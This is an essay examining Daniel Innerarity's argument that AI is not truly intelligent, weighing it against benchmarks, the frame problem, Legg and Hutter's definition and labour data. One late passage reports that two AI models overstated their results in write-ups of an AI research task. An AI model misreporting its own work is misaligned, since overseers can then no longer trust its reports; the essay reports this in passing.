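# Daniel Innerarity on whether artificial intelligence is really intelligent

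## What is Innerarity asking when he doubts that AI is intelligent?

Daniel Innerarity, a political philosopher from Bilbao, writes about how democracies make decisions when problems are complex and knowledge is limited. In recent years he has applied that interest to artificial intelligence (AI). According to the *Biografía de Daniel Innerarity* on his website, he is a professor of political and social philosophy who runs the Institute for Democratic Governance and does research at the University of the Basque Country for the science foundation Ikerbasque. He also holds the Chair on Artificial Intelligence and Democracy at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence. The Spanish government and the European Union fund the chair, which the EUI dates to 2021–2025. In November 2024, a jury led by the philosopher Victoria Camps awarded his book on AI the third Eugenio Trías essay prize.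 The jury praised the book for avoiding "catastrophic" positions, according to America Reads Spanish's *Daniel Innerarity wins the Eugenio Trías essay prize*.

Innerarity has developed his argument about AI across several works since 2020. In *La inteligencia de la inteligencia artificial* ("The intelligence of artificial intelligence"), Innerarity (2020) asked whether the technology deserves the adjective "intelligent". In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, Innerarity (2023) argued that AI cannot take over political decisions. He had submitted that paper to the journal AI & Society in July 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Innerarity (2025) combined the two lines of argument in his prize-winning book, *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* ("A critical theory of artificial intelligence"). Its first chapter, pages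 41 to 94, reuses the title of the 2020 article, and its last chapter follows the section headings of the 2023 paper. He also answered questions from a Brazilian journal in *Nuevos desafíos en la era cibernética* (Innerarity, 2024) and from Silverio (2025) for the magazine Ethic. Also in 2025, the political scientist Ana Sofía Cardenal interviewed him for the Open University of Catalonia (UOC) in *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*.

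### Machines that replace people, machines that augment them

Innerarity opens the 2020 article by asking how far "smart technologies", neural networks and deep learning systems are intelligent. (A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections; deep learning stacks these connections in layers.) He writes that nobody can take for granted that AI is intelligent, or at least that it is as intelligent as people expect, and that perhaps the most useful thing is to ask what would make it as intelligent as possible. Answering that requires identifying what is specifically human about human intelligence, because only then can we see the limits that researchers are trying to overcome. So his doubt starts out as help for people who want better AI. In the abstract he mentions properties of human intelligence that AI has not "yet" managed to imitate, which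 implies that it might still succeed.

The debate behind this question goes back to the 1960s. In Innerarity's account, John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave AI its name, imagined machines able to replace human beings, while J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, two pioneers of interactive computing, thought the computer would augment human intelligence rather than replace people. He places the famous round of this debate at Stanford. The two positions, he says, then hardened into a contrast between artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human ability across the full range of mental tasks, and narrow AI, which engineers build for particular tasks. AGI aims to emulate human intelligence, whereas narrow AI would merely simulate it, producing some of the same results without reproducing the intelligence itself.

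This is hasty, because it conflates three separate questions. Whether AI should replace people or augment them is a question about what machines are for. Whether it is general or narrow is a question about its range. Whether it emulates or simulates human thinking depends on how what happens in the machine relates to what happens in a person. A chess program is very narrow, yet it replaces a human opponent, and a fully general system could be used only as an assistant. A system might also perform every mental task people perform, but by means quite unlike human thinking. It would then be general and, in Innerarity's vocabulary, still a simulation.

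In the 2024 interview, Innerarity says that AI only simulates some aspects of human intelligence and does not carry out all of its tasks, because human intelligence also includes understanding and reflection. He is making two claims. The first is that AI performs only some of the tasks of human intelligence, which progress in AI can refute. The second is that AI only simulates intelligence, which new abilities would not refute, because a better simulation is still a simulation. A critic who lists AI's new achievements therefore answers only the first claim, but a defender who replies by falling back on the second has changed the subject.

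Innerarity then describes the extremes of the current debate. At the start of the century, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that AI would surpass "native" human intelligence in 2029. The physicist Frank Wilczek considers natural intelligence a special case of artificial intelligence. At the other extreme, some people prefer the term "augmented intelligence" because it makes the technology's novelty seem less dramatic, and the engineer Luc Julia says that AI does not exist. Those whom Innerarity calls minimalists regard Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as a super-calculator that is not truly intelligent. They expect such systems to remain so limited that people may one day stop calling them "intelligent".

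Innerarity calls these "grandiloquent debates". Kurzweil and Julia disagree about whether machines are intelligent, or when they will be, but both assume we already know what intelligence is. Innerarity thinks the trouble starts with that assumption. In the 2024 interview, he says the question is what type of intelligence people have in mind when they announce that machines will overtake humans, because there may be a misunderstanding from the beginning.

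### Critical theory and the two adjectives

The title of Innerarity's 2025 book refers to its method, critical theory. Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and their colleagues at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt gave that name to their work from the 1930s on. They wanted to show that social arrangements that seem natural have a history and could be different. Innerarity takes Horkheimer's line "critical theory declares: it need not be so" as a motto. He sits on the institute's council and finished the book there, in Adorno's former office.

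Applied to AI, this means questioning assumptions that people treat as settled. Older critical theorists understood ideology as something hard to see or deliberately hidden. Innerarity thinks the ideology of the digital age is a lack of reflection, with little deliberate hiding. People stop asking what kind of rationality algorithms embody, or come to believe there is no other kind. He distinguishes his critique from two more familiar responses to AI, drafting ethical codes and calling for a pause in development. He looks for the structural conditions that make it possible or impossible to do the right thing, rather than urging people to do it.

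Innerarity writes that philosophers take almost nothing for granted, starting with whether AI is either intelligent or artificial. They ask how well the two adjectives fit artefacts of this kind and how far they apply. He says more about "intelligent", but the book's introduction also gives some reason to question "artificial". There he follows the historian Jon Agar in tracing the roots of the computer to public administration, and recalls that Thomas Hobbes described the state as an automaton and an "artificial man". On this view, algorithms continue, by new means, something that human institutions have long done with files and statistics.

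Others have answered the question that Innerarity leaves open. Kate Crawford, in her book *Atlas of AI*, declares that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, since it consists of minerals, energy and a great deal of human labour. The Spanish philosopher Cortina (2026) cites Crawford's book as an example of very harsh criticism, without siding with it. Luciano Floridi, in *Esto no es inteligencia* (2026) ("This is not intelligence"), treats AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that a system can act and get results without being intelligent. Innerarity's sentence about the adjectives resembles Crawford's but makes a much weaker claim, because he declines to assume that the adjectives apply to AI without denying that they do.

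Innerarity means the question seriously, as shown by a passage from page 42 of his book that Urteaga (2026) quotes at length in *Reseña de Innerarity,D. (2025). Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*. He proposes to examine how far AI is intelligent, what type of intelligence it has, how that type relates to human intelligence, and how AI's spectacular development is forcing us to rethink our own intelligence. He already grants that AI has some type of intelligence when he asks what type it has, so he is not working toward the conclusion that it is all a trick.

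Innerarity does not start from neutral ground. In the introduction, he faults the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development for, among other things, treating a victory of artificial over human intelligence as possible and crediting the technology with exaggerated powers. A few pages later, he writes that the problem with AI, now or later, is too little intelligence, not too much, as long as society has not worked out a balanced and just way of fitting it into human life and the natural environment. This is an odd use of the word, since nobody would ordinarily call a calculator less intelligent because the office around it is badly run. Innerarity is stretching "intelligent" to cover how well a technology fits into the world, and in that sense whether AI is intelligent depends on laws and institutions as much as on the machine.

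Innerarity cares most about the last item on the page 42 list, the rethinking of our own intelligence. In the 2024 interview he says that the great question is not so much what the limits of AI are as what human intelligence properly consists of. He adds that it matters little whether AI is a cognitive prosthesis, a clouding of reason or an unreflective skill; what interests him is that these technologies oblige people to redefine what knowledge means. He had already published that second statement, word for word, in the 2020 article, before ChatGPT came out. One may call this steadiness, but it also suggests that his question depends rather little on what AI can do at the time, and critics will want to challenge him on this.

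### Tesler's theorem

Innerarity's doubt is most open to challenge on an idea he raises himself in that interview, which he calls both "Tesler's theorem" and "the curse of artificial intelligence". The theorem is a quip by the American computer scientist Larry Tesler that intelligence is whatever machines have not done yet. In Innerarity's version, each time AI does something unprecedented, people say it was not properly human after all, only calculation. His example is skill with arithmetic, which was considered an eminent sign of human intelligence until the first calculators began to perform the main operations mechanically. McCarthy made a similar complaint from the engineers' side, that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more.

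The objection to arguing in this way is easy to state exactly. Let H be the set of tasks that people have taken to need intelligence, and let M(t) be the set of tasks that machines can do at time t. Tesler's rule says that what counts as intelligence at time t is whatever remains when M(t) is taken away from H:

I(t) = H − M(t)

The rule is useless as a definition of intelligence for two reasons. First, it removes every member that I(t) and M(t) share, so the sentence "machines can do nothing that counts as intelligent" is always true, whatever anybody builds. No evidence could refute that sentence, so it carries no information about machines. Second, if machines one day did everything in H, I(t) would be empty, and nothing that people do would count as intelligent either.

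Innerarity describes it as a habit, not a definition. It interests him because it makes people repeatedly redefine AI and also pushes them to redefine themselves. This is the closest he comes to answering the objection, which he does not address in these terms.

This answer works fairly well for arithmetic. Before calculators, people who could do long division could usually also read, follow an argument, and notice when a bill made no sense, so arithmetic was a usable sign of wider ability. Calculators could do arithmetic without that wider ability, so arithmetic alone was no longer a reliable sign of it. People had learned that a procedure is enough for something that had seemed to need a mind, which is knowledge about human beings as well as machines. Those who then stopped counting arithmetic as a sign of intelligence were therefore not necessarily cheating.

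But the same words would also cover a less respectable move, in which a person drops each ability from the list only because a machine has acquired it. We can tell the two apart by asking whether the person said beforehand what a machine would have to do and why that ability matters more than the last one. Innerarity's remarks support different answers. He explains the habit of redefining what is human by saying that human intelligence is not something specific, neither a defined function nor even the sum of our capacities. If that is right, no display of capacity can ever show that a machine has it, and the objection returns in full. Yet in the conversation for UOC he names one ability, common sense, as the fundamental difference, and describes it as grasping the context of a situation and coping with incomplete information. He says machines lack it: "everything has to be spelled out for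 them." That claim can be tested. If a machine passed, he would have to concede the point about common sense, even if he then redefined what is human.

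## What does he think human intelligence has that machines lack?

In the first chapter of his 2025 book, Innerarity lists seven features of specifically human knowledge: common sense, reflexivity, implicit knowledge, inexactness, learning, economy and bodily intelligence. He told UOC that common sense is the fundamental one. Reflexivity is the ability to think about one's own thinking. Implicit knowledge is what a person can do or recognise without being able to state a rule for it. Inexactness means getting by with vague or approximate ideas, and economy means reaching a usable decision with little data and effort. Bodily intelligence depends on having a body that moves and perceives.

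Innerarity's inclusion of "learning" is surprising, since the dominant kind of AI is called machine learning, and he told Silverio that algorithms have a spectacular ability to learn, which they owe to their interaction with people. He must therefore mean a human way of learning. His example elsewhere of a child and a cat suggests that he means learning from very little.

### The machine he has in mind

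How much the list proves depends on what machines are like, which Innerarity describes most fully in his 2023 paper. He writes that algorithms decide fairly easily with "if… then" decision trees, where the relation between input and output is clear. A benefits office might use such a program to flag a file if the applicant's declared income differs from the employer's record by more than 500 euros. The program compares the two figures correctly every time but has no information about why they differ. More generally, Innerarity says that AI treats the world as a series of facts that follow logically from rules. It calculates only whether the operations are correct, so it cuts each case off from its context. He compares this with Fordist mass production, which succeeded through standardisation but is poorly suited to activities that do not fit its categories. He adds that algorithms run on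 a 0/1 logic, the complete opposite of ambiguity, and that they end up giving binary responses even when they work with likelihoods.

This is a good description of a rule-based program and a poor one of a trained neural network. Nobody writes rules for the numerical connections, or weights, that the network adjusts in training, and its outputs are usually probabilities. In a simple yes-or-no case, the network adds up weighted evidence into a number z, which may be negative, and converts it into a probability p between 0 and 1:

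p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

None of this involves an if-then rule about benefits or cats. The computer encodes p as a string of zeros and ones, but it can store 0.73 this way as easily as 0 or 1.

Innerarity still has a point about the last step, because somebody has to turn the probability p into a decision. If the office flags every file above 0.5, it treats an applicant at 0.51 exactly like one at 0.99, and the record no longer shows how uncertain the prediction was. But human decisions lose this information too, since a judge with doubts still has to convict or acquit. An office that wanted to keep it could send the files near 0.5 to an experienced official.

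In the introduction to his book, Innerarity acknowledges that learning systems adapt rather than follow preprogrammed rules, and he worries that this makes it harder to trace who is responsible for a decision. Yet much of the 2023 argument relies on the if-then description, which would need further argument to apply to these systems.

The Chilean philosopher Loyola Cortés (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial y comprensión*, distinguishes the two kinds of machine more carefully. Symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols by formal rules, adopts the view of Descartes, Locke and Hume that thinking combines simple elements. Martin Heidegger, Ludwig Wittgenstein and later the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected that view of human thinking. They thought that understanding grows out of practice against a shared background that nobody has written down. Loyola Cortés suggests that neural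 networks come closer to this rival view, in which case some of the best arguments against symbolic AI count in favour of neural networks.

### Common sense, in Dutch and in suitcases

Innerarity told UOC about a case in the Netherlands to show what happens without common sense. Migrants who did not know the language well made a mistake, an algorithm classified it as fraud, and the benefits system turned them down. He says a human would have understood immediately.

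He appears to mean the childcare benefits scandal, over which the Dutch government resigned in January 2021. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the tax authority's risk model used nationality as one factor in scoring files. A civil servant reviewed each high-scoring file by hand but was given no information about the reasons for the score, and many families lost their benefits. The officials presumably had as much common sense as anyone, but the procedure gave them little to apply it to. The case is strong evidence that bad administration can keep people from using common sense, but it hardly shows that a person in the loop would have supplied it.

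A fairer comparison needs a test fixed in advance. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. Change "big" to "small" and it refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show which noun is meant, so a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that by 2019 several language models got more than 90% of such sentences right. They do not conclude that machines have common sense. Withholding that conclusion looks like Tesler's theorem again, but here there was a good reason. A model can often pick the right noun from statistical associations between words, so the test measured less than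 its designers had hoped.

Whole jobs are harder to get right by association. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game design and video production. They gave AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) the client's brief and files, and evaluators judged whether the result was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic (2026) in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

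These numbers are evidence against Innerarity's claim that machines need everything spelled out. A client who orders a floor plan does not write that the doors must open and the bathroom should not lead off the kitchen. A system that needed such instructions could not satisfy four clients in ten. The system that scored 41.3% still falls short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires going back and forth with the client, where common sense about people matters most. But if the limit lay in the nature of the technology, scores should not have risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months.

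There is also evidence for Innerarity's view, though it points to a different fault from the one he names. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed one piece per turn, as people do when they work out what they want while talking. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 language models, performance on six kinds of task was on average 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once. The models tended to guess the missing details early, produce a full answer, and then stick with it when later pieces contradicted it. The models date from early 2025, and the size of the drop may well have changed since. Innerarity defines common sense partly as filling the gaps in incomplete information. These models filled gaps readily, but they were bad at recognising when a gap was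 too large to fill and they should ask.

### The frame problem

Innerarity's deeper reason for expecting machines to fail here is that algorithms cannot determine what is relevant in each situation. He identifies this with the frame problem, which he calls an epistemological problem, not a practical one. He mentions it only briefly, and the term "frame problem" covers two problems of very different difficulty.

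John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original one in 1969, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a robot plans by logic. It has statements about what is true in a situation s, and statements about what becomes true when it performs an action. One of these might be that after it paints a box red, the box is red:

Colour(box, red) holds in Result(paint box red, s)

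Now ask where the box is. Everyone knows that painting a box does not move it, but nothing in the robot's statements implies this. It needs another one:

if Position(box, corner) holds in s, then Position(box, corner) holds in Result(paint box red, s)

Ten actions and 100 facts make 1,000 combinations of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, 20 statements describe the changes and 980 describe what stays the same. A robot with a realistic number of facts would have too many of these trivial statements to process.

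Logicians found a way round this. In *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, Raymond Reiter (1991) replaced the separate statements with one rule per fact: a fact holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false. In the small example, 100 rules replace 1,000 statements. The solution works only if the programmer has listed everything that can make each fact true or false, which is realistic for a warehouse but not for a kitchen with children in it.

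The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Innerarity also cites, described a wider problem in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). He imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. When the bomb goes off, it has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore, when the bomb explodes. People somehow avoid having to examine each item to find out whether it matters, and any machine that has to do so will act too late.

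Dennett's story shows why a robot that reasons through a list would fail, but the problem he described doesn't arise for a trained network, which has no such list. Training gives the network weights that let some parts of the input affect the answer strongly and others hardly at all, so it can ignore the colour of the walls without first considering it. The network may still give weight to the wrong things, especially in a situation unlike its training data, and nobody can tell from the weights whether it will. But people have no guarantee of getting this right either, and we would have to test both to find out how often each goes wrong. Innerarity needs to show that machines cannot pick out what is relevant, and the frame problem shows this only for machines that reason through lists.

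### Two pictures of a cat

Innerarity uses what he calls a classic example to compare how people and machines learn. A child can recognise a cat after seeing only two images, whereas a machine needs an enormous number. He concludes that people handle scarce or poor information better than one might expect.

The comparison counts all of the machine's training but leaves out what the child saw before the two pictures. A two-year-old has already spent several thousand hours looking at objects that move, pass behind one another and have legs. A fair comparison would use a machine that has also had broad earlier training, and such machines learn new tasks from a handful of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that the language model GPT-3 could often pick up a text task from a few examples in its instructions, without further training.

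Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) built *ARC-AGI-2* to test this ability. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The designers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved within two attempts. In spring 2025 the leading models solved a few per cent of them. By December the organisers had recorded a score of more than 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the cat example is meant to show that machines cannot learn something new from two or three cases, it is out of date.

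Innerarity's argument is stronger, though, if one counts all the learning that came before. Warstadt and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, note that children acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much. So the feature he lists as economy holds up rather well, and it seems to be what the cat example really shows. But this is a difference in efficiency, and a student who needs a hundred thousand books to learn what another learns from one may still know the subject at the end.

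### Invention and self-criticism

In the interview with Silverio, Innerarity divides human activity into routine, predictable tasks, which machines can do faster, and creative and inductive ones, in which "machines help little". That division became very hard to maintain in September 2026, when about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Their computer-checked proof establishes that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if the idea was his, there was no routine for turning it into a proof.

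We can learn little about inexactness from the proof, because few human activities are more exact than mathematics. Human beings had fully stated the problem, and a computer could check the answer. Innerarity opened his 2020 article with a passage from Isaiah Berlin about judgment, the ability to weigh a particular situation when no rule settles it. Berlin describes it as holding together a mass of changing, overlapping impressions that move too fast to pin down and label like butterflies. Proving a theorem is very different from that kind of thinking. As for economy, 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours, which equals about a century of uninterrupted work by one agent.

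AI does worse when the goal is less clearly defined. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a method for training AI as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. This partly supports Innerarity, because the models could run experiments but could not match the people who had seen what was worth trying. However, this is a single research problem, and the freelance scores rose quickly, so the result is too limited to support a philosophical conclusion.

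Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which bears on reflexivity. Human scientists do this too, but a researcher who thinks critically about a result should at least catch the worst of it. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures something close to this with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

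A model that guesses on 59% of such questions is poor at detecting the limits of its own knowledge, even though it is among the strongest models there are. So greater ability does not automatically bring reflexivity, in this modest sense, and Innerarity is right to list it separately. But Gemini 4 Argon's figure of 4% counts against him, because if being an algorithm caused this failing, that model would have it too.

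He could reply that engineers can train a machine to decline to answer, and that he means more than this by reflection. He told Silverio that reflection is essential to being human even though we do not reflect all the time, that self-awareness depends on it, and that without it we would lose our capacity to innovate and transform. The reply is fair, since a rate of wrong guesses does not measure reflection in this sense, but it means he can no longer use a machine's performance to show that it lacks reflection.

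### What a body knows

Implicit knowledge and bodily intelligence are hard to separate, since much of what people know but can't put into words is how to move and handle things. Loyola Cortés gives an example from Heidegger's philosophy. We walk into a classroom, look for a chair and sit down without ever thinking about the chair. Similarly, somebody hammering attends to the table they are building and hardly notices the hammer. Dreyfus traced this knowledge to infancy. In his example, American adults playfully provoke their babies into reacting, while Japanese mothers soothe theirs more, and each child absorbs a way of being in the world before it can speak. In Maurice Merleau-Ponty's account of perception, even "up" and "down" get their meaning from how a person would move and act.

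Machines have acquired some implicit knowledge without any of this. A network trained on text writes grammatical sentences although nobody has given it a grammar, and no one can state all the rules it follows. The freelance projects also require a lot of professional know-how that rarely appears in a brief. That leaves knowledge that exists only in doing, such as how to carry a sleeping child upstairs without waking it. None of the results above measures this kind of knowledge, because in every test the machine received and returned text or files.

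People disagree about whether this matters for intelligence. In Telos' *Inteligencia artificial*, a survey of doubts about the name, the philosopher Carlos Madrid holds that reasoning means operating in a surrounding world with a body and a context. Telos contrasts his view with that of transhumanists who believe a mind could move to a machine. Dreyfus went further than Madrid in one respect. He held that common sense cannot be a procedure in a machine at all, because it depends on an enactive process, in which a living being makes sense of its surroundings by acting in them (Aguirre Franco, 2024).

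Innerarity therefore has to choose how to understand common sense, the feature he considers fundamental. If he follows Dreyfus, it depends on having a body, and scores on freelance projects cannot show whether a machine has it. If he keeps the definition he gave UOC, which does not mention a body, then machines can already do some of what it describes, and more than they could a year ago.

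## Is AI a rival to human intelligence or a different kind of thing?

Machines could have less common sense than people and still overtake us in most of what we do. Innerarity thinks that people who worry about this start from a confusion. He explained why in a single answer in his 2024 interview, after the journal asked whether human or artificial intelligence should have the last word. Innerarity's argument has four steps:

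1. AI only simulates some aspects of human intelligence, which goes beyond calculation and speed to understanding and reflection.
2. People who forecast that machines will overtake us are talking only about the analytical abilities of "instrumental intelligence".
3. Human and artificial intelligence are therefore two different intelligences.
4. So there may be no rivalry, competition or threat of substitution between them.

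Innerarity qualifies the conclusion with "puede ocurrir" ("it may be"). He was less guarded in a lecture in Santiago for the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America. According to Diario Digital, he said that we overrate the intelligence of machines and underrate our own, and above all that we wrongly suppose both point in the same direction and do the same things.

Innerarity's claim that forecasters measure only calculation and speed is doubtful, even for older forecasts. When Kurzweil bet against Kapor in 2002, the two agreed to settle the matter by the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a machine and with people and has to tell which is which. Today's forecasters ask about whole professions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses as milestones an AI that equals the best human AI researchers and one that can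 automate nearly all white-collar work. Innerarity can call all of this instrumental reason, the Frankfurt School's term for skill at finding means to an end without asking whether the end is worth having, but then the term covers most of what people do for a living.

The conclusion doesn't follow from difference alone, either, because things of different kinds can compete. Farmers replaced their horses with tractors, though the two have very little in common.

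### A category mistake or an ambiguous word

Innerarity's argument resembles an accusation of what philosophers call a category mistake. Gilbert Ryle illustrated this kind of mistake in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) with a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor thinks the university is another building, when it is the way all of these are organized. A question that rests on such a mistake has no answer. If talk of AI overtaking human intelligence rested on one, a forecast that it will happen would make no sense.

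In the interview, Innerarity speaks of an "equívoco desde el comienzo", not a "category error". "Equívoco" can mean either a misunderstanding or an ambiguity, and ambiguity fits his argument better because he thinks forecasters say "intelligence" when they mean only its analytical part. Once they specify that part, their forecast makes sense and may well be true. Innerarity would then have to argue that being overtaken in analytical intelligence matters little, which is harder than showing that someone has used a word loosely.

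Innerarity would have a better case for a category mistake if he held that AI is not intelligent at all, but he wavers on this. In his book he declines to assume that AI is intelligent, yet a few pages earlier he warns that it is dangerous to delay "more intelligent systems". In the interview he starts from the premise that AI merely simulates aspects of intelligence, but concludes that it is one of "two different intelligences". A simulation of something is not normally a second variety of it, just as a flight simulator is not a kind of aircraft. If AI only simulates intelligence, then there is one intelligence here, not two.

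### Acting without understanding

Floridi avoids this difficulty because he calls AI a form of agency and rejects the word "intelligence". In *Esto no es inteligencia* he adds that this agency is intrinsically fallible, and in *Luciano Floridi*, an interview for the Argentine newspaper Perfil, Fontevecchia (2026) reports his view that AI understands nothing. Floridi's position is more consistent than Innerarity's, but it doesn't remove the worry about rivalry, because something that acts and produces effects can take over a task without understanding it.

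Crawford, who calls AI neither artificial nor intelligent, gives another reason for denying it intelligence in *Atlas of AI*. She objects that these systems cannot discern anything without extensive training on large datasets, or without rules and rewards set in advance. This proves little by itself, since children also need years of teaching to learn to read.

By the functional definition, AI plainly is intelligent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave a formula for it:

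Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and an environment μ is any task or game that a computer could in principle run. V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and simpler environments count for more. One with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one-millionth. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. The formula has no term for how the agent arrives at its actions, or for whether it understands them. A language model that writes software, plays games and drafts contracts scores in many more environments than a chess program, which scores in very few, so the language model is more intelligent by Legg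 and Hutter's definition.

The philosopher Ned Block had already attacked definitions of this type in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every turn of every possible hour-long conversation. It would talk as well as a person just by looking up what its programmers wrote, and Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. His example supports Innerarity against Legg and Hutter by giving a reason to think that how a system gets its results matters as well as the results. It doesn't show that present systems are like Block's machine, which would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. A trained network is small enough to run in a data centre and has to compose replies that nobody stored in it.

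Innerarity says that human intelligence includes understanding, but in the interview he doesn't say what understanding is. It could mean an ability. In this sense, someone understands an accounting rule if they can explain it, apply it to a new case and notice when it no longer fits. Tests can detect this ability, and machines have some of it. Understanding could also mean a conscious grasp, and no test of performance would settle whether a machine has that. A machine may lack understanding in this second sense and still be able to do accounts.

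### Competing for the same work

Economists call two goods substitutes if people buy less of one when the other gets cheaper. By this standard, AI is a rival to accountants if firms hire fewer accountants as AI gets cheaper, even if the two think very differently.

Innerarity accepts part of this. He told Silverio that we should talk about tasks more than jobs, because each job contains many tasks and machines will replace only some of them. He often welcomes this replacement, since the tasks are hard and repetitive. He thinks that if society acts well, people could have less work and share it out better, although this will take democratic debate and cause conflicts. So when he doubts that there is a threat of substitution, he must mean that machines will not replace human intelligence as a whole, since he accepts that they will take over some of what people now do.

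That would be little comfort to somebody looking for work. If ten people each spend six hours out of ten on tasks that AI takes over, and the amount of work stays the same, four people can do what remains. All ten keep their jobs only if there is enough new work or they agree to shorter hours. Describing the change in terms of tasks rather than jobs is more accurate, but it doesn't show how many jobs will be left.

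The American figures so far are ambiguous. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The decline comes from employers not hiring these workers rather than dismissing them. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level workers was 3% to 8% below its average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed in the broader economy.

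This is what we would expect if AI were taking over beginners' tasks, but the researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the gap. Newer figures point the other way. According to Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the fields that seem most exposed to AI. However, not every opening leads to a hire, and the overall hiring rate stayed at 3.4%. The evidence doesn't establish that AI is already displacing office workers on a large scale, nor does it suggest that they are protected because AI differs in kind from human intelligence.

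### The 2023 call for a pause

Innerarity mainly criticises people who fear something worse than unemployment. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Innerarity (2023) replied the next month in the French journal *Esprit* with *Moratoire artificiel*, which he later reworked for the introduction to his book.

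Several of his objections to a pause are practical. It would favour companies that already had large language models. States competing over technology would not agree on binding rules, and leading firms had no motive to slow down voluntarily. Laboratories might go on training in secret, making a fairly open field opaque. It was also unclear whether research or its applications should stop, and stopping medical AI would lead to deaths. In Esprit he added that some early signatories had never taken such measures themselves, and named Elon Musk, who had dismantled the ethics committees in his companies, an example he left out of the book.

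His other objections follow from the view that human and artificial intelligence are different. He thinks the letter exaggerates AI's powers and so draws attention away from present problems such as discrimination and disinformation. In Esprit, he recalls that losing to machines at chess and Go was no catastrophe, and that inventions that do certain things better than us are nothing new. He also sees a contradiction in calling the threat so grave while treating six months as enough to neutralise it.

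The contradiction depends on a reading that the letter does not support. The signatories asked for a pause of "at least" six months so that laboratories could agree on safety rules, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They could ask for this without believing that a pause would itself make AI safe. They also said that they did not want to halt AI development in general, which answers much of the objection about medicine. The dangers they listed included "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace us, so they recognized that artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence and feared it partly for that reason.

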